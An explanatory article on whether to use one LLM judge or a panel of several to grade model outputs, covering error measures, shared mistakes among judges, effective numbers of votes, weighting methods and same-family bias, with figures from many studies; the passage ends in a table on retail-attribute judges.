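# One LLM judge or several: how to choose when evaluating model outputs

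## What an LLM judge does, and what a second one could add

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade another model's output. Models now write more summaries, customer replies and code than people could read in full. Older automatic measures look for words that an output shares with a reference answer, and they get simple things wrong. For example, a test for exact matches rejects a correct date if the day and month are in a different order from the reference. People grade better, but they are slow and expensive. An LLM judge can read free text and costs far less than a person, but it also makes mistakes, so some teams combine the verdicts of several judges. Two or more different models judging the same output are called a panel (some papers say "jury"). Whether a panel is worth its cost depends largely on what kind of mistakes its members make.

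### Inside one verdict

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes all LLM judges in the same terms. A judge receives an output to grade, the grading criteria (often called a rubric), an instruction about the form of the verdict and sometimes a reference (a trusted answer or source text). It returns a verdict and may add an explanation or suggestions for improvement.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) give a short judge prompt in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They ask the judge to compare an answer with a reference, treat differently formatted dates and alternative spellings as the same, and reply only "True" or "False". One of their sample questions is who was mayor of New York City when Fiorello La Guardia was born. The answer under test names Frank Edson and adds La Guardia's date of birth and later career. The reference is William Russell Grace, so the right verdict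 is "False". Without the reference, the judge would have to know who was mayor in December 1882 to recognize that this fluent, detailed answer is wrong.

A judge can give a pass/fail verdict, a score, say from 1 to 10, or a pairwise choice, where it reads two outputs and picks the better one. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends pairwise or pass/fail verdicts as more reliable, and warns that judges tend to favour longer answers and can be swayed by the order of the two answers in a pair. Order affects even fairly capable models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped.

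Some outputs need no LLM judge because a unit test can run the code or a script can confirm that the refund reached the database. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises using deterministic graders wherever possible and LLM graders where necessary. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for practitioners, makes the same distinction between failures that an objective rule can catch and failures that take human judgment. Exact checks can still go wrong. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench, in part because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". It scored 95% after researchers fixed the bugs and gave the model a less restrictive set-up. A sensible tolerance for rounding is a better fix for that kind of check than a vote among language models.

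### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose an expert labels 200 outputs, 40 of them bad, and a judge then passes or fails each one. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Expert: bad | Expert: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge fails it | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Judge passes it | 10 | 152 | 162 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The 10 bad outputs that the judge passed are missed failures. The 8 good outputs that it failed are false alarms. The detection rate is the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%.

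Judge and expert agree on 182 of the 200 outputs, or 91%, which flatters the judge. A judge that passed everything would agree with the expert 80% of the time and catch nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.91. The chance agreement $p_e$ is the probability that the two labels would match if they were unrelated, which is 0.19 × 0.20 for "bad" plus 0.81 × 0.80 for "good", or 0.686. Kappa is about 0.71, and it is 0 for the judge that passes everything.

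Even a careful table of this kind leaves considerable uncertainty. hamel.dev recommends 100 to 200 expert labels for each type of failure, with 30 to 50 bad outputs in the final test set where possible. With 40 bad outputs, a measured detection rate of 75% is compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 86%.

Judges with similar overall accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the verified solutions provided. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 96.4% and 96.3%, but 44% of DeepSeek's errors were wrong answers that it passed, compared with 79% of Claude's. A developer worried about missing failures would not treat the two as interchangeable. Both accuracies are probably slightly too high, because the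 study treated the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed. A mistake shared by nearly all of them would therefore have been counted as correct.

### Which errors more verdicts can remove

A developer can get more verdicts on an output by asking the same judge again (repeated runs), asking one model with differently worded prompts, or using a panel of different models. How much each helps depends on whether the error is random variation between runs, a bias specific to one model, or a mistake that all the models share.

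Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, separate these errors with some simple algebra. Take a system's average score over $n$ test questions, with $m$ answers to each question and $K$ judges drawn from a pool of $P$. The variance of that average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{question} + \frac{V_{answer}}{m} + \frac{V_{rest}}{mK}\right) + \frac{V_{judge}}{K}\cdot\frac{P-K}{P-1}$$

The three terms in brackets are noise from the choice of questions, the variability of the answers and the judges' remaining inconsistency, and all three shrink as the test set grows. The last term, outside the brackets, comes from each judge's own offset, its habit of scoring above or below the rest of the pool. It contains neither $n$ nor $m$, so with one judge it stays at $V_{judge}$ however many questions the developer adds. With two judges from a pool of five it falls to $0.375\,V_{judge}$, and with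 three to about $0.17\,V_{judge}$.

Those offsets can be large. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, a Qwen judge gave GPT-5.2's answers an average score of 7.91 out of 10, while a Gemini judge gave them 9.71. For every system Zhu and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, judge offsets made up more than 94% of the variance of a score based on one judge and one answer per question.

Each offset is a distance from the pool's average, and the formula doesn't measure how far that average is from the truth. If every judge in the pool overrates long answers, the average does too, and adding more judges from the pool won't correct it. *CARE* (2026) names verbosity and formality as features that may sway all the judges at once. Shared mistakes can greatly reduce the information a panel provides. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that one nine-model panel provided about as much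 information as two independent judges.

Repeated runs can reduce only the random part of a judge's error. Yang and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs built to mislead judges. One run was right 46.3% of the time, a majority of three runs 47.5%, and a majority of five 48.2%, all slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The model made mostly the same mistakes in every run, so voting could correct few of them.

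Rewording the prompt can change a judge's ratings a lot, but using different models seems to average out bias better. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested this on ratings of sentiment and toxicity, with human ratings as the standard. Groups of three different models under one prompt had 27.9% less bias than a single judge on sentiment and 18.6% less on toxicity. When the prompts and rating scales varied as well, the reductions rose to 37.0% and 34.6%. Varying only the prompt within one model did worse than varying the model, and so did varying only the scale, once they excluded one problematic scale. Adding a second judge helped most, and judges beyond the third added little. A single judge's average bias was only 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity on a seven-point scale, so the best groups reduced it by a few hundredths of a point, which for many purposes would not justify tripling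 the cost.

### What the verdict is for

The right number of judges also depends on what happens to the verdict afterwards.

One use of an LLM judge is to compare two systems on average, for example to decide whether a new version beats the old one. Random errors mostly cancel in the average. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed answers to 500 prompts three times at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. The overall scores were similar, at 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between win, tie and loss from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the overall score changed little.

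The instability varies a lot from judge to judge. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times each and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The study's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped about 5% of its verdicts but still ranked the same models at the top in every run. For the two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

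So a developer comparing averages can often rely on one judge and a long list of questions, as long as the judge's bias affects both systems equally. That condition may not hold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction for judge error that fits the first model may not fit the second. For comparisons, a developer can use several judges without making more calls by assigning the questions to them in rotation. In resampled data from MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues found that a single judge named a different winner from their full five-judge panel 51% of the time, while rotation did so 20% of the time. Because they measured both against the panel's own ranking, the result shows how well rotation imitates the panel, but not whether the panel was right.

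Blocking a single bad output is a harder test for a judge, because later verdicts can't cancel out a wrong decision about whether to send the refund email. Yorke's 21.2% matters a great deal here, though the instability was mostly in close calls. Prompts that the judge had scored as an exact tie changed outcome 43.4% of the time on a rerun, compared with about 5% for those with the clearest margins. A second judge may help with close calls if it errs on different outputs, but the developer then has to choose a voting rule for when the two disagree.

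Live monitoring covers many outputs, and failures are usually rare. Suppose the judge from the table, which detects 75% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, checks 100,000 outputs a day, of which 1% are bad. It flags 750 of the 1,000 bad outputs and 4,950 good ones, so only about 13% of its flags are correct. Running a second judge on every output doubles the cost. Running it only on the 5,700 flagged outputs costs little and could remove many of the false alarms, but it can't catch the 250 failures that the first judge passed. Live traffic also arrives without expert labels, as Anthropic points out, so a team that wants to know its detection rate has to keep sampling outputs and labelling them by hand.

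### The 2024 case for panels

Later studies often cite Verga and colleagues, of the AI company Cohere, for the argument in favour of panels. In 2024 the usual judge was GPT-4, a large and expensive model. Verga and colleagues proposed replacing it with three smaller models from different families: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A family is the models of one developer, or those built on one base model. The team tried the panel in three settings: questions that take one search to answer, questions that take several, and a chat benchmark, Arena Hard, in which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline. They count six datasets, with HotpotQA appearing in both question settings.

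The first three columns give each judge's kappa with human graders. The last gives Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the judge's ranking of models matches the ranking from human votes.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA (one search) | Arena Hard (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
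| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in every column and cost seven to eight times less. At the time, it cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo.

How much of this was due to having a panel is less clear. Haiku alone also beat GPT-4 in every column. On Natural Questions it led GPT-4 by 0.122, compared with the panel's 0.136, and on HotpotQA it beat the panel. The kappa tables have no GPT-4 judge for the two datasets that need several searches, where Command R narrowly beat the panel on HotpotQA (0.886 to 0.871) and Haiku did so on Bamboogle (0.898 to 0.896). The Arena Hard gap is also smaller than it looks. The tau values imply that, of the 36 pairs the nine models make, the panel put 32 in the right order and GPT-4 put 30.

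GPT-4 was also using a prompt that did not suit it. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was reasoning too much about a simple matching task, and when they told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The same prompt lowered GPT-3.5's kappa to 0.509 and the panel's to 0.699, below GPT-4's. A panel inherits its members' weaknesses, and one prompt may not suit all of them.

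A more modest argument for the panel is still reasonable. The best single member changed from dataset to dataset, while the panel came first or second on every one. A developer with no human labels cannot know beforehand which small model will be best, and using a panel reduces the risk of picking badly. The saving came from using small models, and three judges priced like the large one would have cost three times as much as one.

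### What the choice depends on

The choice between one judge and several depends on four things. The first is whether the judges make the same mistakes, since a vote can only correct an error that some of them avoid. The second is whether the task has one right answer, like naming the mayor of New York in 1882, or is one on which careful people differ, like rating the toxicity of a sentence. A split panel means something different in each case. The third is how harmful a missed failure is compared with a false alarm, which determines how many votes it should take to stop an output. The fourth is how well the developer can check the judges against people, because without labelled examples nobody can tell whether a second judge is catching the first one's errors or repeating them.

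## How shared mistakes shrink a panel

A developer with a set of labelled examples can count how often two judges make the same mistakes and use that to estimate how many effective votes a panel of them provides. The estimate of two effective votes for a nine-model panel came from this kind of count.

### What independent votes would gain

The classic argument for voting comes from the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, who made it in 1785. If voters are equally accurate, are each right more than half the time, and make their mistakes independently, then the majority is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

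If three judges each give the right pass/fail verdict 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges, it would be right 98.0% of the time.

Multiplying the probabilities like this is valid only if one judge's error makes the others no more likely to err. Now suppose that in 39% of cases all three judges copy a single verdict, which is itself right 80% of the time, and that they vote independently in the other 61%. (Real judges don't copy each other, but a fluent wrong answer that fools one model may fool the rest, with the same effect.) Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is now right with probability

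$$0.39 \times 0.80 + 0.61 \times 0.896 = 0.859$$

The panel's advantage over one judge has shrunk from 9.6 percentage points to 5.9. Nine judges would reach 91.0%, and even an unlimited number couldn't exceed 92.2%, because voting can't correct mistakes in the 39% of cases where the judges effectively share one verdict.

The error correlation between any two of these judges is 0.39. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of outputs. If they always erred together, both would be wrong on 20%. With the copying, both are wrong on 10.24%, and the correlation is how far that figure lies along the range from 4% to 20%, which is (10.24 − 4) / (20 − 4) = 0.39. On a labelled set of 200 outputs, two judges with 40 errors each would share about 8 errors if they were independent and about 20 at this correlation.

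Shared mistakes also make a unanimous verdict less trustworthy. Three independent judges agree on the right verdict 51.2% of the time and on the wrong one 0.8% of the time, so 1.5% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong. With the copying, 11.7% are wrong.

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. This agreement was higher among more accurate models. Using one model's answers as the answer key for the others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had made the same mistake.

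### Effective votes

Survey statisticians have long had a formula for this kind of problem, since interviewing ten people from one household tells them less than interviewing ten strangers. Let $V$ be the variance of a single vote. The average of $k$ independent votes has variance $V/k$. If every pair of votes has correlation $r$, the variance of the average is larger:

$$\frac{V}{k}\,\bigl(1 + (k-1)\,r\bigr)$$

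The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine judges. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. As the number of judges grows, the result approaches $1/r$, so at this correlation a panel of any size would have fewer than 2.6 effective votes.

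| Error correlation | 2 judges | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.82 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.20 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 5.00 |
| 0.39 | 1.44 | 1.69 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| 0.60 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.67 |

Three judges with a correlation of 0.20 provide about as much information as nine with a correlation of 0.39. Finding judges that make different mistakes will therefore usually help a developer more than adding judges of the same kind.

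An effective number of 2.18 means that the average of the nine votes is about as noisy as the average of 2.18 independent votes of the same quality. It measures redundancy, not accuracy. If three judges are each right 99% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, they have only 1.07 effective votes, but their majority is still right about 99% of the time.

Even when all the judges' accuracies are known, the correlation between pairs doesn't settle how accurate the majority will be. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses an exact formula for the gain of a three-way vote over its best member:

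$$\text{gain} = 1 - B - 3D + 2F$$

Here $B$ is the best member's accuracy, $D$ is the average share of items that a pair gets wrong together, and $F$ is the share that all three get wrong. In the copying example, $B$ is 0.80 and $D$ is 0.1024. With those values, $F$ can be anywhere from 0.0048 to 0.1024, so the majority could be right between 70.2% and 89.8% of the time. The copying example is near the top of that range, at 85.9%, because its shared mistakes usually involve all three judges. The worst case is when judges fail in pairs, because the two wrong judges then outvote the right one.

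Kim's data come from models answering questions, not judging, but they show how often a correct minority is outvoted. In every trio from pools of 20 to 30 models, some member was right on at least one item that the best member got wrong. Yet the majority beat the best member in only 9.95% of trios on MMLU-Pro (a broad exam), 4.68% on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and 0.61% on MuSiQue (where answers require several steps of reading). Many of these trios combined strong models with much weaker ones, which a developer choosing a panel would try to avoid.

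The share of items that every member of a group misses caps the accuracy of any voting rule. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine this share. On a set of mathematics problems, 67 models all failed on 5.2% of the items, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations, although this result depends on only 17 problems.

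### Nine judges on four datasets

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Most of the test was natural language inference, in which the judge reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or leaves it open ("neutral"). If the premise is that a man is playing a guitar on a stage and the hypothesis is that he is performing for an audience, careful readers could choose either "entailment" or "neutral".

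Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three sources in ChaosNLI, a collection with 100 human labels per item, and treated the most common human label as the right answer. Two of the sources, MNLI and SNLI, use the three labels above. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge chooses which of two hypotheses better explains what happened between two observations. Kohli also ran the judges on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers and the right choice is fixed in advance.

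| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel beat the best judge only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000. That margin is smaller than the number of tied votes Kohli had to break arbitrarily, which was 11. On the other datasets, the best judge won by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

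The comparison is somewhat unfair to the panel, because Kohli identified the best judge using the same labels used to score it. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench. A developer who had chosen Claude for its SNLI score would have got 68.3% on MNLI, less than the panel's 72.0%. The judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was clearly better than a judge picked at random.

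When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong far more often than independent judges would have been. They gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous labels would have been wrong. Agreement was still informative, since the panel was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items but only 63.1% of the rest.

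On 51 MNLI items, none of the nine judges gave the right label, so by Chen's argument no vote among them can exceed 94.9% accuracy. On 26 of these items the judges wrongly leaned towards "contradiction", although only 16.5% of all the items were real contradictions. The majority vote made 280 errors, so on the other 229 errors at least one judge was right but was outvoted.

Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made the panel slightly worse. The error correlation rose to 0.456, the effective number of votes fell to 1.94, and accuracy dropped from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation directly. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature all left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18.

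Six of the nine judges made the panel less accurate on MNLI. Accuracy rose when Kohli dropped any one of them, and dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it the most, by 1.3 points. Choosing judges from different families was not enough to avoid the problem, because they were almost as strongly correlated as judges from the same family.

### Where the 94% comes from

To estimate how much accuracy the panel lost to shared mistakes, Kohli simulated how the same nine judges would perform if they voted independently. For each judge, Kohli tabulated how often it gave each label when the right answer was entailment, neutral or contradiction. Kohli made separate tables for items with low, medium and high disagreement among the human labellers, because a hard item can mislead several judges that have little else in common. The simulation then drew each judge's vote independently at random from the relevant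 table and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times per item.

On MNLI, the simulated panel was correct about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. The gap was 14.0 points on SNLI, 7.6 on AlphaNLI and 6.8 on RewardBench.

These shortfalls depend on how finely the simulation measures difficulty, and three levels are coarse. Some items in the "high" group are surely much harder than others, but the simulation treats them alike, so it gives the panel a good chance on items that nearly every model gets wrong. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall with three levels and 13.5% with ten. Across the language-inference datasets, at least 66% remained unexplained. Human disagreement is also only a rough guide to what models find hard. If every item had its own difficulty level, the shortfall would disappear, because the simulation could only draw each judge's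 actual verdict. The 94% is a useful point of comparison, but there is no reason to think that a better choice of models would reach it.

The effective number of votes has a similar problem, because it also counts shared difficulty as correlation. When Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, they amounted to only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, and the formula would give about 3.9 to 5.5 for nine labels. The language models' 2.2 to 2.5 should therefore be compared with about four or five votes, not nine, though it still shows that the models were more alike than people are.

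A developer deciding whether to pay for more judges may not care much whether the judges fail together because an item is hard or because they have learned the same bias. Another similar judge is unlikely to help in either case.

### Contested items and older models

A more serious objection is that Kohli's items were unusually contested. Nie, Zhou and Bansal built the MNLI and SNLI parts of ChaosNLI from items on which only three of the five original labellers had agreed (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, 2020). On such items, a judge that disagrees with the majority may not have made a mistake in the ordinary sense. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got "wrong", 36 were in the third with the most human disagreement. On average, 35 of the 100 people had chosen the panel's answer.

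Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the AlphaNLI part, because Nie and colleagues used the whole development set of an existing benchmark and didn't select items for disagreement. On that set, the panel had 2.48 effective votes, only slightly more than on the contested items.

Kohli also separately analysed the 179 MNLI items on which at least 80% of the human labellers agreed. The effective number rose to 2.67, still far below nine. This is evidence that ambiguity doesn't explain everything, but the sample is small, because Kohli's check found that the estimate stabilizes only at about 200 to 300 items.

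RewardBench is probably the best reply, because its right answers don't depend on a vote among labellers. Errors there were more correlated than on any of the language-inference sets, and the panel had 1.99 effective votes. Part of that correlation may come from the format, since all nine judges tended to favour the first answer in a pair despite an instruction not to. Voting still can't remove that bias, because all nine share it.

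Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same three tasks and found that they provided only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Other definitions of effective size gave higher numbers.

*STRIVE* (2026) provides some evidence from a different kind of task, grading the plausibility of sentences. The six better judge configurations had an average error correlation of 0.49, and their majority vote scored nine points below the best of them, a difference of about three items in a set of only 30. All 11 configurations missed the same five items.

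All of these tasks ask for a short label or a choice between two options. Kohli points out that judges' errors may be more or less correlated when they evaluate open-ended writing or review code. A developer with that kind of task should measure the correlation on a few hundred labelled outputs instead of assuming it is 0.39.

### Can better weighting recover the lost votes?

Because a correct minority so often loses the vote, giving some judges more weight than others seems natural. The best-known way to do this without labels is the Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979. It starts with a guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates from it how often each judge makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to weight the votes for a better guess, repeating both steps until the answers stop changing.

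Dawid-Skene assumes that, given the correct label, the judges err independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) explains that rules with this assumption count the same evidence several times when judges share a mistake. In the copying example, such a rule would assign 98.5% confidence to a unanimous verdict that is right 88.3% of the time. The problem can get worse as Dawid-Skene repeats its steps, because judges that make the same mistake agree with one another and so look accurate, while a judge that correctly disagrees with them looks unreliable.

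Kohli tried Dawid-Skene and two methods that were given some of the right answers. One weighted each judge by its accuracy. The other used the correlations between the judges' errors to spread the weight across judges that tend to make different mistakes.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
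| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted using correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting barely changed the results, closing at most about 11% of the distance to the simulated independent panel. The correlation-based weights did more on RewardBench, closing 20.6%, but they made the panel worse on AlphaNLI. The best single judge beat every method on every dataset except MNLI.

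Kohli goes further than the evidence in concluding from this that no weighting scheme can get a third independent view out of about 2.2 effective votes. The formula describes an equally weighted average, so it doesn't limit what unequal weights could achieve. Kohli also didn't test newer methods that explicitly model the judges' shared errors, and two groups have reported sizeable gains from those.

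Balasubramanian and colleagues add a term for each pair of judges that describes how the two tend to vote together. In the most flexible version, these terms can differ between good and bad outputs. Suppose that judges tend to disagree on good summaries but vote together on bad ones. Strong agreement would then point to a bad summary, even if all the judges had called it good. With six judges, the method was right 90% of the time on whether a passage answered a question, 79% on toxic comments and 68% on whether a summary was factually correct. A weighted majority vote that assumed the judges were independent scored 82%, 72% and 61%. Fitting the method didn't require correct labels, but it needed between 1,000 and 3,000 items.

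*CARE*, by Jitian Zhao, Changho Shin and colleagues, uses the correlations among all the judges' scores to separate direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many judges' scores at once. They assume that the strongest hidden factor is quality and treat the others, such as length, as confounders. Each judge's weight then depends on how closely its scores follow the quality factor. A second version, for pass/fail verdicts and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups that err independently of one another and uses the joint pattern across the groups to separate quality from the confounders.

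They tested the method on 12 public datasets with 11 to 20 small judges (0.6 to 14 billion parameters). It had the lowest average error on each of the six datasets with numerical scores. The last column of the table compares it with the best of the four simpler methods they tried.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Plain average | CARE | Cut in error against the best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
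| ASSET (simplified sentences, 0–100) | 31.15 | 33.66 | 27.63 | 5% |
| FeedbackQA (answers) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 8% |
| Review-5K (research papers) | 2.61 | 2.27 | 1.96 | 14% |
| Summarize from Feedback | 1.42 | 1.39 | 1.33 | 3% |
| UltraFeedback (chat answers) | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 8% |
| Yelp (star ratings) | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.69 | 25% |

Zhao and colleagues' headline result is a 26.8% cut in error on UltraFeedback compared with a majority vote, a poor way to combine numerical scores. Compared with a plain average, the cut is about 9%. The UltraFeedback reference scores also come partly from GPT-4, so a mistake it shares with the judges could count as correct.

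One of the two versions had the best accuracy on five of the six classification and preference datasets. The largest gain was on choosing the better of two summaries, where the second version was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best older method. But the wrong version could do worse than a simple majority. On SHP, a set of human preferences between answers, the second version scored 69.5%, the majority 62.6% and the first version 54.3%. Dawid-Skene was even more erratic in the same tests, beating the majority by 10.5 points on the summaries but scoring 15 points below it on each of two datasets about which answer is better or safer.

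The clearest shared mistake in *CARE* comes from a test with worthless answers. The judges saw the right answer and had to say whether a response matched it. When the response was only "Thought process:", the majority accepted it 67.4% of the time. The second version of the method cut this rate to zero, but when the response was only "Solution", it cut the rate only from 55.8% to 37.1%.

The method depends on quality being the strongest influence the judges share. If they all favour long answers over good ones, the strongest factor will be length. In simulations where a confounder dominated the correlations, the first version's performance fell towards chance. The second still performed well, but Zhao and colleagues had given it the correct grouping of the judges, which a developer would have to estimate.

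It is also unclear how much of the gain would carry over to a panel of strong models. In one analysis, the method gave Mistral-7B a loading of 0.80 on the quality factor and Llama-3.2-1B a loading of about zero. Some of the gain may therefore come from ignoring judges that contribute almost nothing, and a developer could simply leave those judges out.

Neither group compared its method with the best single judge, a comparison that Kohli's panels mostly lost. Zhao and colleagues also used 15% of each dataset as a validation set to tune their settings. A developer with that many labelled examples could use them to find the best judge instead.

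## Judges from the same model family

A developer who wants judges that make different mistakes will probably start by picking them from different model families. Judges from the same family may share mistakes, so that a second one adds little to the first. A judge may also favour outputs from its own family, which can bias a comparison even when it is the only judge.

Suppose a company is choosing between an assistant built on Qwen and one built on Llama. If it uses two Qwen judges and both miss the same invented refund policy, the second judge was a waste of money. If Qwen judges prefer Qwen's phrasing, the Qwen assistant gains an unfair advantage whether the company uses one judge or two. Switching to a single Mistral judge would remove that advantage, but the Mistral judge might also miss the invented policy.

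On factual questions, a judge can favour models from its own family because they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and found that this inflated scores, especially for weaker models from the same developer. Models more accurate than the judge lost marks because they were right on questions that the judge got wrong. Giving the judge a reference answer should remove much of this effect, but not a preference for a familiar style.

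### Which models err together

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models tend to choose the same wrong answer. Their data came from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models) and Helm (71 models). The first row of the table is the predicted agreement between two models of average accuracy from different developers, counting only questions that both got wrong. The other rows show how many percentage points each factor adds to that figure.

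| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline agreement | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Helm, high accuracy raised agreement about six times as much as sharing a developer did. A panel of the strongest models from several companies may therefore be less varied than it appears. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the effect of sharing a developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

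These figures don't translate directly into error correlations between judges. Two pass/fail judges that are both wrong always give the same verdict, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong about the same output.

Models from different companies can also make very similar mistakes. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

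### Three judges from one family or from three

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, measured error correlations among judges on an online retail task. Each judge read a product description and decided whether it supported a stated attribute, contradicted it or left it open. For example, a description of a laptop stand with a "Silver Finish" supports the colour silver, contradicts black and leaves the weight open. The Amazon team used seven models, each from a different family, with three prompts per model, and ran the resulting 21 judge configurations on 12,726 products.

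The error correlation averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Over all pairs it was 0.36, so the 21 configurations provided 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6 effective votes. For a developer who can afford three calls per output, the same formula gives

$$\text{one family: } \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.53} = 1.46 \qquad \text{three families: } \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.34} = 1.79$$

Using three families adds a third of an effective vote for the same number of calls. Scarinci and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of the majority vote for every choice of families.

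| Judges | Calls | Average accuracy | Best choice of families |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% | 92.1% |
| One family, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% | 92.9% |
| Three families, one prompt each | 3 | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| Three families, three prompts each | 9 | 93.7% | 94.5% |
| All seven families, three prompts each | 21 | 95.2% | |

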